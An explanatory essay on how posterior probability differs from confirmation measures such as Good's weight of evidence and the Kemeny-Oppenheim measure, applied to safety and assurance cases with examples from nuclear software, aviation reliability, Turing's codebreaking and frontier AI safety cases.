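# Confirmation measures and posterior probability in weighing evidence for a safety claim

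## What is the difference between a probable claim and a well-supported one?

In safety engineering, a safety claim is a statement that a system lacks some dangerous property, and evidence is any observed result that bears on the claim, such as a passed test. Someone who has to act on a claim may want to know how probable it is given the evidence, which is its posterior probability. They may also want to know how far the evidence favours the claim over its negation, which philosophers of science quantify with a family of confirmation measures. A claim can have a high posterior probability and a low degree of confirmation, or the reverse.

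### Claims, evidence and safety cases

Engineers bring claims and evidence together in a safety case, which a UK defence standard defines as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that provides "a compelling, comprehensible and ..." for a given use in a given environment (UK Ministry of Defence, *Safety Case*). According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and, from about 2024, the most advanced AI systems. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases because they are mostly made after development and argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it, whereas the older industries start the case at the design stage and maintain it until they retire the system.

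"Assurance case" is the broader term, covering the same kind of argument about any critical property, including security. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes a method in which the case is a tree. The top claim is at the root, argument steps break it down into narrower claims, and every branch ends in evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses "claim" to mean a statement about the system and its environment that is either true or false. Evidence is a description of, or pointer to, an observation or experiment.

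*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a taxonomy for AI that distinguishes absolute claims (the system is acceptably safe for summarising documents, say) from marginal ones (it is at least as safe as the version already in use). A claim may also include a probability. In the worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the top claim is that a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

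That figure is easy to confuse with the probability that the claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day, and whose predictions of this kind have been wrong one time in twenty. The prediction "sunny all day" therefore deserves 95% confidence. Similarly, an assessor could be 60% or 99% sure that RobotCorp's risk is below 1 in 10,000. The probabilities discussed from here on are probabilities that a whole claim is true, whatever the claim states.

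Probability is needed because a measurement does not logically entail the claim it supports. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step inside the tree of claims to be deductive, so that the narrower claims guarantee the broader one, but the evidence at the ends of the branches cannot provide that guarantee. Barrett and colleagues give a hypothetical example from a case about AI and cyberattacks, where the evidence is a successful test of an emergency protocol for taking a dangerous system offline. The test supports the claim only if test conditions resemble real ones, and there may be a defeater, meaning a specific reason for doubt, such as the possibility that staff might not follow the protocol under pressure. Someone therefore has to judge how strongly the test supports the claim.

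### Prior, likelihood, posterior and odds

The example throughout is an invented industrial plant with a monitor that should shut the plant down when it enters a hazardous state. Let C be the claim that the monitor detects every specified hazardous state, and ¬C the counterclaim that it misses at least one. Let E be the evidence that the monitor passed the agreed test campaign.

The prior, P(C), is the probability an assessor gives the claim before considering the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) explains that it reflects how plausible the claim is on other grounds. For the monitor, those grounds might be its manufacturer's record or the simplicity of its design. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such probabilities as subjective, meaning that they are human judgements on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

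The likelihoods are probabilities of the evidence given the claim or its negation, rather than of the claim given the evidence. P(E|C) is the probability of a pass if the monitor detects everything. It is 0.98 in the example, not 1, because a sound monitor could still fail a campaign through a fault in the test rig, among other causes. P(E|¬C) is the probability of a pass if the monitor has a blind spot. It is 0.20 in the example, since the tests might happen to miss the states that the monitor misses. The two numbers need not add to 1, because they are probabilities of the same result under different assumptions.

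The posterior, P(C|E), is the probability of the claim given the pass, which here means the chance that a monitor that passed is good. The 0.98 is the chance that a good monitor passes, and it is easily mistaken for the posterior.

Bayes' theorem connects them. For the claim and for the counterclaim it gives

P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(¬C|E) = P(E|¬C) × P(¬C) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower removes P(E), the overall probability of a pass, which is often awkward to estimate:

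P(C|E) / P(¬C|E) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

In its odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the claim (the first bracket) by the likelihood ratio (the second bracket) to give the posterior odds (the term on the left). Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability.

The likelihood ratio for the monitor is 0.98 / 0.20, or 4.9. An assessor who began undecided, with a prior of 0.5, or odds of 1, ends with odds of 4.9, which is a probability of 4.9 / 5.9, or about 0.83. An assessor with a different prior would multiply their prior odds by the same 4.9 and reach a different probability.

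### Carnap's two senses of confirmation

Saying that the passed campaign "confirms" that the monitor works is ambiguous. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two senses of confirmation in the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962). The first is firmness, which is how probable the hypothesis is on the evidence, or P(C|E) in the notation above. The second is increase in firmness, which is how much the new evidence raised that probability, and it depends on how P(C|E) compares with P(C).

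Suppose an assessor gives the monitor a prior of 0.95 because of its long service in similar plants. A review then finds its paperwork in order. Monitors that work have orderly paperwork 98% of the time, but those with a blind spot have it 96% of the time, because whoever overlooked the blind spot did not write it down. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, so the odds rise from 19 to about 19.4 and the posterior is 0.951. This is higher than the 0.83 of the undecided assessor who saw the test campaign, but the review barely changed the odds, while the test campaign multiplied them nearly fivefold.

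Bloomfield and Rushby argue against using only the posterior probability, P(C|E), to judge evidence in an assurance case. A high posterior may just reflect a high prior, so confidence in the claim is not the same as confidence that the evidence justifies it. Barrett and colleagues adopt this point when they apply the method to AI.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a less artificial example involving a test oracle, which engineers use to decide whether the outcome of each test is correct. The evidence for the oracle's soundness is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. An assessor might well rate the posterior as "high". But the requirements have changed a little since then, and good performance on the old version gives no information about how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value without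 further facts about the oracle and the requirements. I think the example is persuasive mainly because the initial rating seems so reasonable.

A claim can also be well supported but improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of a very rare disease, which can remain improbable after a positive test even though the test raised its probability. As an invented example, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test comes back positive for 99% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, the likelihood ratio is 19.8, about four times that of the monitor's test campaign. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of disease, but it raises the probability only from 0.1% to about 1.9%.

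The same result counts against the hypothesis that the patient is healthy, but the probability of that hypothesis stays above 98%. Safety engineers can see this pattern in systems with a good record. Suppose a claim starts at 0.99, and then an incident occurs that would be ten times as probable if the claim were false. The odds drop from 99 to 9.9, but the posterior is still about 0.91. Someone who checked only whether the posterior was above 0.9 would see no reason to react.

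Philosophers have had trouble keeping firmness and increase in firmness apart. Fitelson, in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, notes that Carnap devoted almost all of his book to firmness but tended to switch between the two senses in his early work. Carnap rejected one early candidate for measuring firmness because it would never let past experience change expectations about the future. Fitelson finds this a somewhat strange objection to a measure of firmness, since it concerns the lack of any increase in firmness.

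Maher's *Confirmation Theory* (2005) shows that Carl Hempel, whose studies in the 1940s shaped the subject, also mixed the two senses of confirmation. Hempel held that one piece of evidence cannot confirm two incompatible hypotheses. This is true of firmness if confirmation requires a probability above one half, because two incompatible hypotheses cannot both exceed it, but it is false of increase in probability. Before two tosses of a fair coin, "heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each have a probability of 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, both probabilities rise to 1/2.

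Hempel also held that evidence which confirms a hypothesis confirms everything that follows from it. This holds if confirmation means firmness (a high posterior probability), but fails if it means an increase in probability. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red stays at 1/2. So in a tree of claims, evidence that supports a claim at the end of a branch may not support the claims above it, even if they follow logically. To address this, Bloomfield and Rushby require strong support for every component of a compound claim.

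Everyday usage does not settle whether "confirmed" means that a claim is probable given the evidence or that the evidence raised its probability, and Maher argues that it fits neither sense. People would not ordinarily call a hypothesis confirmed when the evidence had lowered its probability, even if it remained probable. Nor would they say that one toss landing heads confirms that a fair coin will land heads 1,000 times running, although it doubles the probability. A test report that says the results "confirm" a safety claim could therefore be using the word in either sense, and it would be worth asking which.

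### What makes a number a confirmation measure

Confirmation measures, as the term is used in the rest of this discussion, concern increase in firmness. The minimum requirement is a condition on their sign. A confirmation measure is

- positive when P(C|E) is greater than P(C),
- zero when the two are equal,
- negative when P(C|E) is less than P(C).

The posterior fails this test because it is never negative. Subtracting one half from it does not help, since the result would still be positive in the incident example, where the evidence counted against the claim.

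If the prior is neither 0 nor 1, the likelihoods determine the sign of a confirmation measure. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds exceed the prior odds exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1, that is, when P(E|C) is greater than P(E|¬C). For the monitor, these likelihoods are 0.98 and 0.20, so a pass supports the claim whether the assessor initially doubted or believed it. The sign condition does not determine how large the measure should be, and many formulas satisfy it, including Good's measure and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure.

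Weighing evidence for a safety claim includes weighing evidence against it, which confirmation measures represent with negative values. Hájek and Joyce's *Confirmation* describes confirmation theory as covering "counter-support" as well as "support". If a pass raises the probability of the claim, a failure must lower it, though not necessarily by a similar amount. A sound monitor fails the campaign with probability 0.02 and a defective one with probability 0.80, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.025. A failure therefore divides the odds on the claim by 40, while a pass multiplies them by 4.9.

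This matters in practice because people who assemble safety cases are usually looking for evidence that the system is safe. To reduce bias, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a confirmation measure that treats claim and counterclaim symmetrically, because the assessor then has to consider how the evidence could disprove the claim as well as support it. In the monitor example, the assessor would ask where the 0.20 came from, that is, which blind spots the campaign would have exposed and which it would have missed.

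## Why is it hard to say how probable a safety claim is, given the evidence?

Assessors who start with different priors for the shutdown monitor can remain far apart after the same passed test campaign. Take a sceptic with a prior of 0.1. A pass can happen because the monitor is sound and passes, which has probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, or because it has a blind spot and passes anyway, which has probability 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. The total probability of a pass is 0.278, and the posterior is the sound monitor's share of that total:

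P(C|E) = 0.098 / 0.278 ≈ 0.35

The undecided assessor, with a prior of 0.5, reached about 0.83, and an optimist with a prior of 0.9 would reach about 0.98. The assessors agree on the test result and both likelihoods, but the sceptic still thinks the monitor probably has a blind spot, while the optimist puts that chance at about 2%.

More independent evidence would bring the sceptic and the optimist closer together. If the monitor passed a second, independent campaign with the same likelihoods, the sceptic would move to 0.73 and the optimist to more than 0.99. A third pass would take the sceptic to 0.93. Statisticians call this swamping the prior. But a second campaign may not be independent. If the same team generates the tests in the same way, the second campaign will probably miss any blind spot that the first one missed. Suppose it misses it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the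 second pass is then 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and the sceptic moves only from 0.35 to 0.37.

### Where a prior could come from

One way to set a prior is to count how often similar systems turned out to be sound, but this requires deciding which systems are similar. Suppose 18 of the manufacturer's last 20 monitors had no blind spot, but only 2 of the 20 monitors built so far with this new type of sensor had none. Counting by manufacturer gives a prior of 0.9 and counting by sensor gives 0.1, so the posterior after the passed campaign is 0.98 or 0.35. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is worst for new systems, because they differ from all earlier ones in some way that may matter.

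Software engineers have the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a forecast from past products can be wrong because the sample was unrepresentative of its population, or because the new product does not belong to that population. They ask how similar, if at all, building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system (one that controls an aircraft electronically). Answering would require a convincing measure of similarity between software products and between the processes that produce them, and they say no such measure exists.

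Even an agreed reference class may be too small to help much. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past applications. If an assessor starts with no view about the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten applications, this probability is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new product falls short. They think this is probably optimistic, since it assumes the new project is similar to the old ones.

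Without a usable count, the assessor has to rely on judgement, and people with different roles may judge differently. Barrett and colleagues note that outsiders can find it hard to trust an AI developer's probabilities if they cannot reproduce them or see the reasoning behind them. They propose a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. In their version, language models replace the experts, which makes the procedure easier to repeat. It does not show that the resulting number is right, and a critic who distrusts the models has no more reason to adopt their prior than the developer's.

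Experts can also disagree about how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts had evidence about the production process, the tests and the code, but they could not agree that it supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because the plant also had a simpler hardware protection system for which a stronger claim was possible. The regulators accepted the revised figure. The experts never settled their disagreement about the original claim, but the safety case no longer depended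 on it.

Asking experts for more detailed probabilities may not help. Bishop and colleagues say it is hard to get even one or two points of a prior distribution from an expert, and that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme tails, where claims about rare failures lie. Laboratory studies have also found that people's stated probabilities change with the wording of the question.

Small differences in these judgements can matter a lot once a safety case combines them. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, in which every component had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. If an assessor gave each component 98% instead, and treated them as independent, confidence in the main claim would be 0.98 to the seventh power, or about 87%. It is hard to see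 what evidence would lead an expert to say 99.3% rather than 98%.

Adding up the doubts gives a lower bound on overall confidence however the components depend on each other, and it also requires about 99.3% for each of the seven, so the assumption of independence is not the main cause of the problem. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have since proposed a method that treats claims differently according to how they depend on each other. They recommend using it alongside logical scrutiny and the search for objections, which remain the main ways of evaluating a case.

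### Why testing seldom settles claims about rare failures

When a claim concerns rare failures, a single success is almost as probable under the counterclaim as under the claim. Suppose the claim is that a flight control system fails on average once in 10⁹ hours, and the counterclaim is that it fails on average once in 10⁸ hours. A failure-free hour is nearly certain under either, so the likelihood ratio for one such hour exceeds 1 by only about nine parts in a billion. Multiplying the odds by 4.9, as the monitor's single campaign did, would take about 177 million failure-free hours, or roughly 20,000 years.

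The figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour comes from civil aviation, where Littlewood and Strigini describe it as the most frequently quoted requirement for catastrophic failures. They calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They then work out what a period of perfect operation can tell an assessor who brings no prior belief to the problem. Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour. The probability that the system survives t₀ hours of testing is e^(−λt₀). If the assessor starts with a flat prior over λ, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior density of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours, e^(−λt), over that posterior gives

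P(no failure in the next t hours | no failure in t₀ hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of running for another 10⁹. The assessor would need to see 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure before giving the system even odds of surviving another 10⁹.

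Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that the flat prior is unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor with genuine prior beliefs. The requirement is now a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours, and the test lasts 10³ hours without a failure. They looked for priors that would lead the assessor to conclude that the system meets the requirement. The assessor can reach this conclusion only by starting very close to it. In one example, the assessor's probability that the system would survive 10⁶ hours had to be 0.458 before the test, which raised it to 0.5. Another prior that led to the same conclusion started at 0.499.

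The difficulty also arises without Bayesian statistics. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used standard life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system until some fail. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but Butler and Finelli say that cost rarely allows more than 10. One failure would also give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

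Correcting faults during the test does not make the approach workable. Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model, which predicts how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, to data from six experimental programs. They extrapolated to the point where each program would meet the same requirement. Just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take about 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

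These results apply to very low failure rates in systems that run continuously, and testing can do much better in other cases. A protection system that only acts on demand may wait months for a real demand, while its testers can simulate thousands in that time. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives one input a day and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second needs an expected 1.32 years of testing, instead of more than a million years. Testing is also practical when the claim is more modest. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, 4,602 representative demands without failure are enough for 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. After Sizewell B received its licence, extensive operational testing of the protection software supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

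### Asking for only part of a prior

Some researchers accept that assessors can't be expected to specify a full prior but still want a posterior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which a group at City, University of London has done much to develop, the assessor specifies only the parts of the prior that they can justify. The method then searches all the priors consistent with those parts for the one that gives the least favourable posterior. If the system is acceptable even on that prior, the assessor doesn't need to specify the rest.

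Suppose the claim is that the monitor fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, and the evidence is 1,000 demands without a failure. The assessor is willing to say only that they are 90% sure of something stronger, namely that the monitor fails on no more than 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, since any better monitor would have been more likely to produce the observed successes. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but a clean record is as probable as a false claim allows. The two likelihoods are 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368, so

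P(C|E) ≥ (0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957

The assessor can therefore claim a posterior of at least 0.957 without describing the rest of the prior. But a critic who gives the stronger statement a prior probability of only 50% gets a lower bound of 0.71 from the same test.

The guaranteed posterior also depends on the form of the partial prior. If the assessor had said only that they were 90% sure of the 1 in 1,000 claim itself, the least favourable prior would put 90% of the probability at the threshold and 10% just above it. No realistic number of tests could distinguish these two values, so the guaranteed posterior would remain at 90%.

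Bishop and colleagues calculate a related quantity, the probability that the system fails on its next demand, because engineers can use it in the safety case for a whole plant. Their expert is 99% sure that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005, but doesn't say how the remaining 1% of belief is distributed. Before any testing, the worst case is that this 1% falls on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or 0.010495, about 20 times the expert's bound of 0.0005.

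Fifty failure-free demands rule out a system that always fails. In the worst case, the expert's initial 1% doubt is now concentrated on a failure probability of about 0.02, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that the system had about a 36% chance of passing all 50 tests. A system with a failure probability of 0.0005 had about a 97.5% chance. The expert's doubt therefore falls from 1% to about 0.37%, and the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand falls to 0.000573.

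This figure can never drop below 0.0005, however many successes follow, because the method places all of the expert's favourable belief at exactly that value. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too pessimistic. They propose that the expert state a probability that the system has no faults, which might be reasonable for a simple design with some formal verification. The table gives their worst-case probabilities of failure on the next demand. In every row, the expert is 99% sure that the system's true probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005.

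| Prior probability of no faults | Before testing | After 50 failure-free demands | After 1,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.010495 | 0.000573 | 0.000504 |
| 0.1 | 0.010445 | 0.000521 | 0.000423 |
| 0.5 | 0.010245 | 0.000318 | 0.000189 |
| 0.9 | 0.010045 | 0.000118 | 0.000032 |

Before testing, the figures in the rows hardly differ. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the highest figure is about 16 times the lowest, so in this case the added evidence made the choice of prior more important.

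The first column also shows how a small doubt can account for most of the risk from a system with little operating history. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of newly certified airliner models, 90% of which have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who knows only that the model is new faces a risk of up to about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the 10%. The proportions are hypothetical, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

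Strigini suggests supporting the main claim with a backup claim that would hold even if the main one were false. For example, if the assessor could be certain that the worse models were no worse than 10⁻⁴, the bound would fall to about 10⁻⁵. The backup claim limits the initial risk, and safe operation then lowers the bound further.

Being conservative can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare a full uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure as equally likely, with a partial prior, which specifies only how much probability the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of that failure probability. To reach a 99% probability that the software will handle its next 46 demands correctly, 4,602 failure-free demands are needed with the uniform prior and 46,861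 with the partial one. If one failure occurs, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With some other partial priors, no amount of later success would be enough after a single failure.

The method is also conservative only about the prior. Bishop and colleagues assume that the test oracle is perfect and that the test demands represent real operation. If either assumption is wrong, the calculated "worst case" could be too optimistic. The simpler versions also assume that each demand succeeds or fails independently of the others. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, although assessors can include their doubts about it in the calculation.

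Assessors also cannot use the same worst-case prior for every purpose. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, distinguishes the expected rate of fatalities per mile from confidence that the rate is below some bound. The worst-case prior is different for each, and using the wrong one gives an answer that is too optimistic.

When the claimed failure rate is very low, the conclusion can depend mostly on the part of the prior that the assessor states. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider someone who is 95% confident that a system contains no critical faults. They say that n hours without a failure then make another 10 × n hours without a critical failure likely, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who has no prior belief, gets only even odds of another n. This is a large improvement,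 but 95% confidence that there are no critical faults already implies, before any testing, at least a 95% chance of never seeing a failure caused by one, so anyone who doubts the 95% will want to know what justifies it. Salako and Muhammad likewise acknowledge that conservative inference about ultra-high reliability needs partial priors that strongly influence the result, and say that more work is needed on how to obtain them from diverse kinds of evidence.

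## How do Good's measure and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure weigh evidence?

A passed test campaign leaves the sceptic, the undecided assessor and the optimist with very different probabilities that the shutdown monitor is sound, but it multiplies the odds of all three by 4.9. Good's measure, which takes its name from the British statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of that multiplier. Taking logarithms in the odds form of Bayes' rule turns the multiplication into an addition:

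log posterior odds = log prior odds + log [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

The last term is Good's measure, or the weight of evidence. It equals the log posterior odds minus the log prior odds, so it is the distance that the evidence moves an assessor along a scale of log odds. To express it in decibans, one takes the logarithm to base 10 and multiplies by ten. On this scale even odds are 0, odds of 10 to 1 on the claim are +10, and odds of 10 to 1 against it are −10. A pass is worth 6.9 decibans to each assessor:

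| Assessor | Prior | Prior log odds (decibans) | Weight of the pass | Posterior log odds (decibans) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1 | −9.5 | +6.9 | −2.6 | 0.35 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0 | +6.9 | 6.9 | 0.83 |
| Optimist | 0.9 | 9.5 | +6.9 | 16.4 | 0.98 |

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good derives the logarithm from a few assumptions. He assumes that the weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false, and that the posterior should depend only on the weight and the prior. Two results of equal weight would then take an assessor from the same prior to the same posterior, which by Bayes' rule requires equal likelihood ratios. Good concludes that the weight must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio.

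He also wants the weights of successive pieces of evidence to add up, as on a pair of scales with favourable evidence in one pan and unfavourable in the other. Likelihood ratios multiply, and the logarithm turns products into sums. The assumptions determine the measure except for the size of its unit. Philosophers who prefer measures that depend on the prior reject the first assumption.

### Codebreaking and the deciban

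Good learned the method from Alan Turing. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, Good (1979) recalls that he was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when both worked on German ciphers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The codebreakers had to choose between hypotheses about a cipher using many clues, most of them weak.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that became available in typeset form seven decades later, explains the method with made-up medical statistics. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds that a particular dead man did so are 1/4, or −6.0 decibans. There are three clues:

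- He died in bed, as do 2/3 of men who die of heart failure and 1/4 of other men. The ratio is 8/3, or 4.3 decibans.
- His father died of heart failure, which is true of 2/5 of the first group and 1/6 of the second. This adds 3.8 decibans.
- His bedroom was on the ground floor, which is true of 1/2 and 1/20. This adds 10 decibans.

The clues total 18.1 decibans. Adding the prior of −6.0 gives 12.1, or odds of about 16 to 1 that heart failure killed him.

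In real codebreaking, many of the weights were negative. A Vigenère cipher shifts every letter in a column of the message by the same number of places, so a codebreaker can try a shift and check whether the decoded letters look like English. Turing tries key B on a column of nine letters. Three S's, an O and an A count in its favour by a total of 29 half-decibans. A C, a W and a V count against it by 20, and a single Q, which is very rare in English, counts against it by 26. The total is −17 half-decibans, or −8.5 decibans. With 26 equally likely keys, the prior odds on B were 1/25, and these nine letters lower them to about 1/177.

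Turing called a tenfold change in the odds a ban, after the town of Banbury, where printers produced the codebreakers' score sheets. He called a tenth of a ban a deciban, by analogy with the decibel. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. Good considers this about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive, but he relies on the analogy with loudness and cites no experiment. He is proud of having suggested that the codebreakers record whole numbers of half-decibans instead of entries such as 3.6, which saved writing and eyestrain.

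Likelihood ratios of 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20 correspond to about 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 decibans.

The formula is older than the codebreaking. According to Good, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a special case of it in 1878, and Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published the relation between the likelihood ratio and the odds in 1921. Forensic scientists now use the log likelihood ratio to report evidence (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2025, *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*). Developers of speaker verification software, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person, also use it.

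### Keynes's weight of argument

The word "weight" has another meaning in the theory of probability. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes uses it for the amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence therefore always increases weight in Keynes's sense, even when it lowers the probability of the conclusion.

Suppose the monitor passes one campaign and fails another, independent one with the same likelihoods. The pass adds 6.9 decibans and the failure subtracts 16.0, so Good's total is −9.1. Keynes's weight increases with both results. Good's measure is zero both for an untested claim and for a claim with a long test record whose favorable and unfavorable results cancel out, but Keynes's weight is much greater for the second.

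Good called this idea "crummy" and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. He suggested that anyone who wanted a number for it could add up the weights while ignoring their signs, which would give 22.9 decibans for the pass and the failure together. Keynes himself was unsure how important the idea was.

A net weight of evidence near zero could mean that the tests were uninformative or that strong results conflict, and someone should investigate any conflict. A safety assessor can't tell which is true from the net weight alone, so the safety case should also list the separate items of evidence.

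In the published discussion of Good's paper, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld suggested that Keynes was looking for a way to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Good agreed that his own measure could not settle this alone, because how much evidence is enough also depends on the prior and the stakes.

### Kemeny and Oppenheim's degree of support

In *Degree of Factual Support* (1952), the mathematician John Kemeny and the philosopher Paul Oppenheim set out to define precisely the degree to which known facts support a hypothesis. They distinguished this support from the hypothesis's credibility, which is close to what Carnap called firmness.

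Kemeny and Oppenheim use the example of Einstein's general theory of relativity before 1919. The theory implies that gravity bends light, but no observation had yet supported that prediction. They hold that the facts then supported the theory much better than they supported the prediction. Yet the prediction follows from the theory, so anyone who gave the theory a credibility of 80% had to give the prediction at least as much, even though it had very little factual support of its own.

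Kemeny and Oppenheim laid down conditions that a measure of support should meet, and Good reports that these led them to the formula

KO = [P(E|C) − P(E|¬C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|¬C)]

The numerator gives the measure its sign, and the denominator keeps it between −1 and 1. KO is 0 when the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false. It reaches 1 when the evidence could not have occurred if the claim were false, and −1 when the evidence could not have occurred if the claim were true. Swapping the claim and the counterclaim changes only the sign. Good's measure has the same symmetry, but it goes to infinity where KO reaches 1 and to negative infinity where KO reaches −1.

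Bloomfield and Rushby use KO in their test oracle example. The old validation record is as probable for an unsound oracle as for a sound one, so the numerator is zero, which makes the measure zero.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by P(E|¬C) shows how KO relates to the likelihood ratio, LR:

KO = (LR − 1) / (LR + 1)

Good's measure and KO both depend on the two likelihoods only through their ratio, and both rise whenever that ratio rises. They are therefore ordinally equivalent, meaning that they rank pieces of evidence in the same order and differ only in scale.

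| Likelihood ratio | Good's measure (decibans) | KO |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −20.0 | −0.98 |
| 1/10 | −10.0 | −0.82 |
| 1/4 | −6.0 | −0.60 |
| 1/2 | −3.0 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the likelihood ratio by ten always adds 10 decibans to Good's measure. On the KO scale, going from a ratio of 1 to 10 adds 0.82, but going from 10 to 100 adds only 0.16. KO therefore separates weak evidence from moderate evidence clearly, but gives different strengths of strong evidence similar scores near the ends of its scale.

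*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) uses a coin example that shows this compression. A coin is either fair or double-headed, and it lands heads 20 times in a row. Each head is twice as probable with the double-headed coin, so 20 heads give about 60 decibans of evidence and a KO of 0.999998. If the coin came from a barrel holding one double-headed coin and a billion fair ones, the prior is −90 decibans, and the coin is still almost certainly fair after the 20 heads. Ten more heads would multiply the odds by about 1,000, bringing the evidence to 90 decibans and the odds to about even, but would raise KO by only about 0.000002. Claims about very rare failures involve ratios of this size when the prior is low, so decibans suit them better.

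Bloomfield and Rushby want the weight of evidence for a claim to cross some threshold before the claim can serve as a premise in the safety argument. A threshold on one measure can be converted to an equivalent threshold on the other, so the choice of scale doesn't affect which evidence qualifies. For example, requiring KO to exceed 0.9 is the same as requiring the likelihood ratio to exceed 19, or Good's measure to exceed 12.8 decibans.

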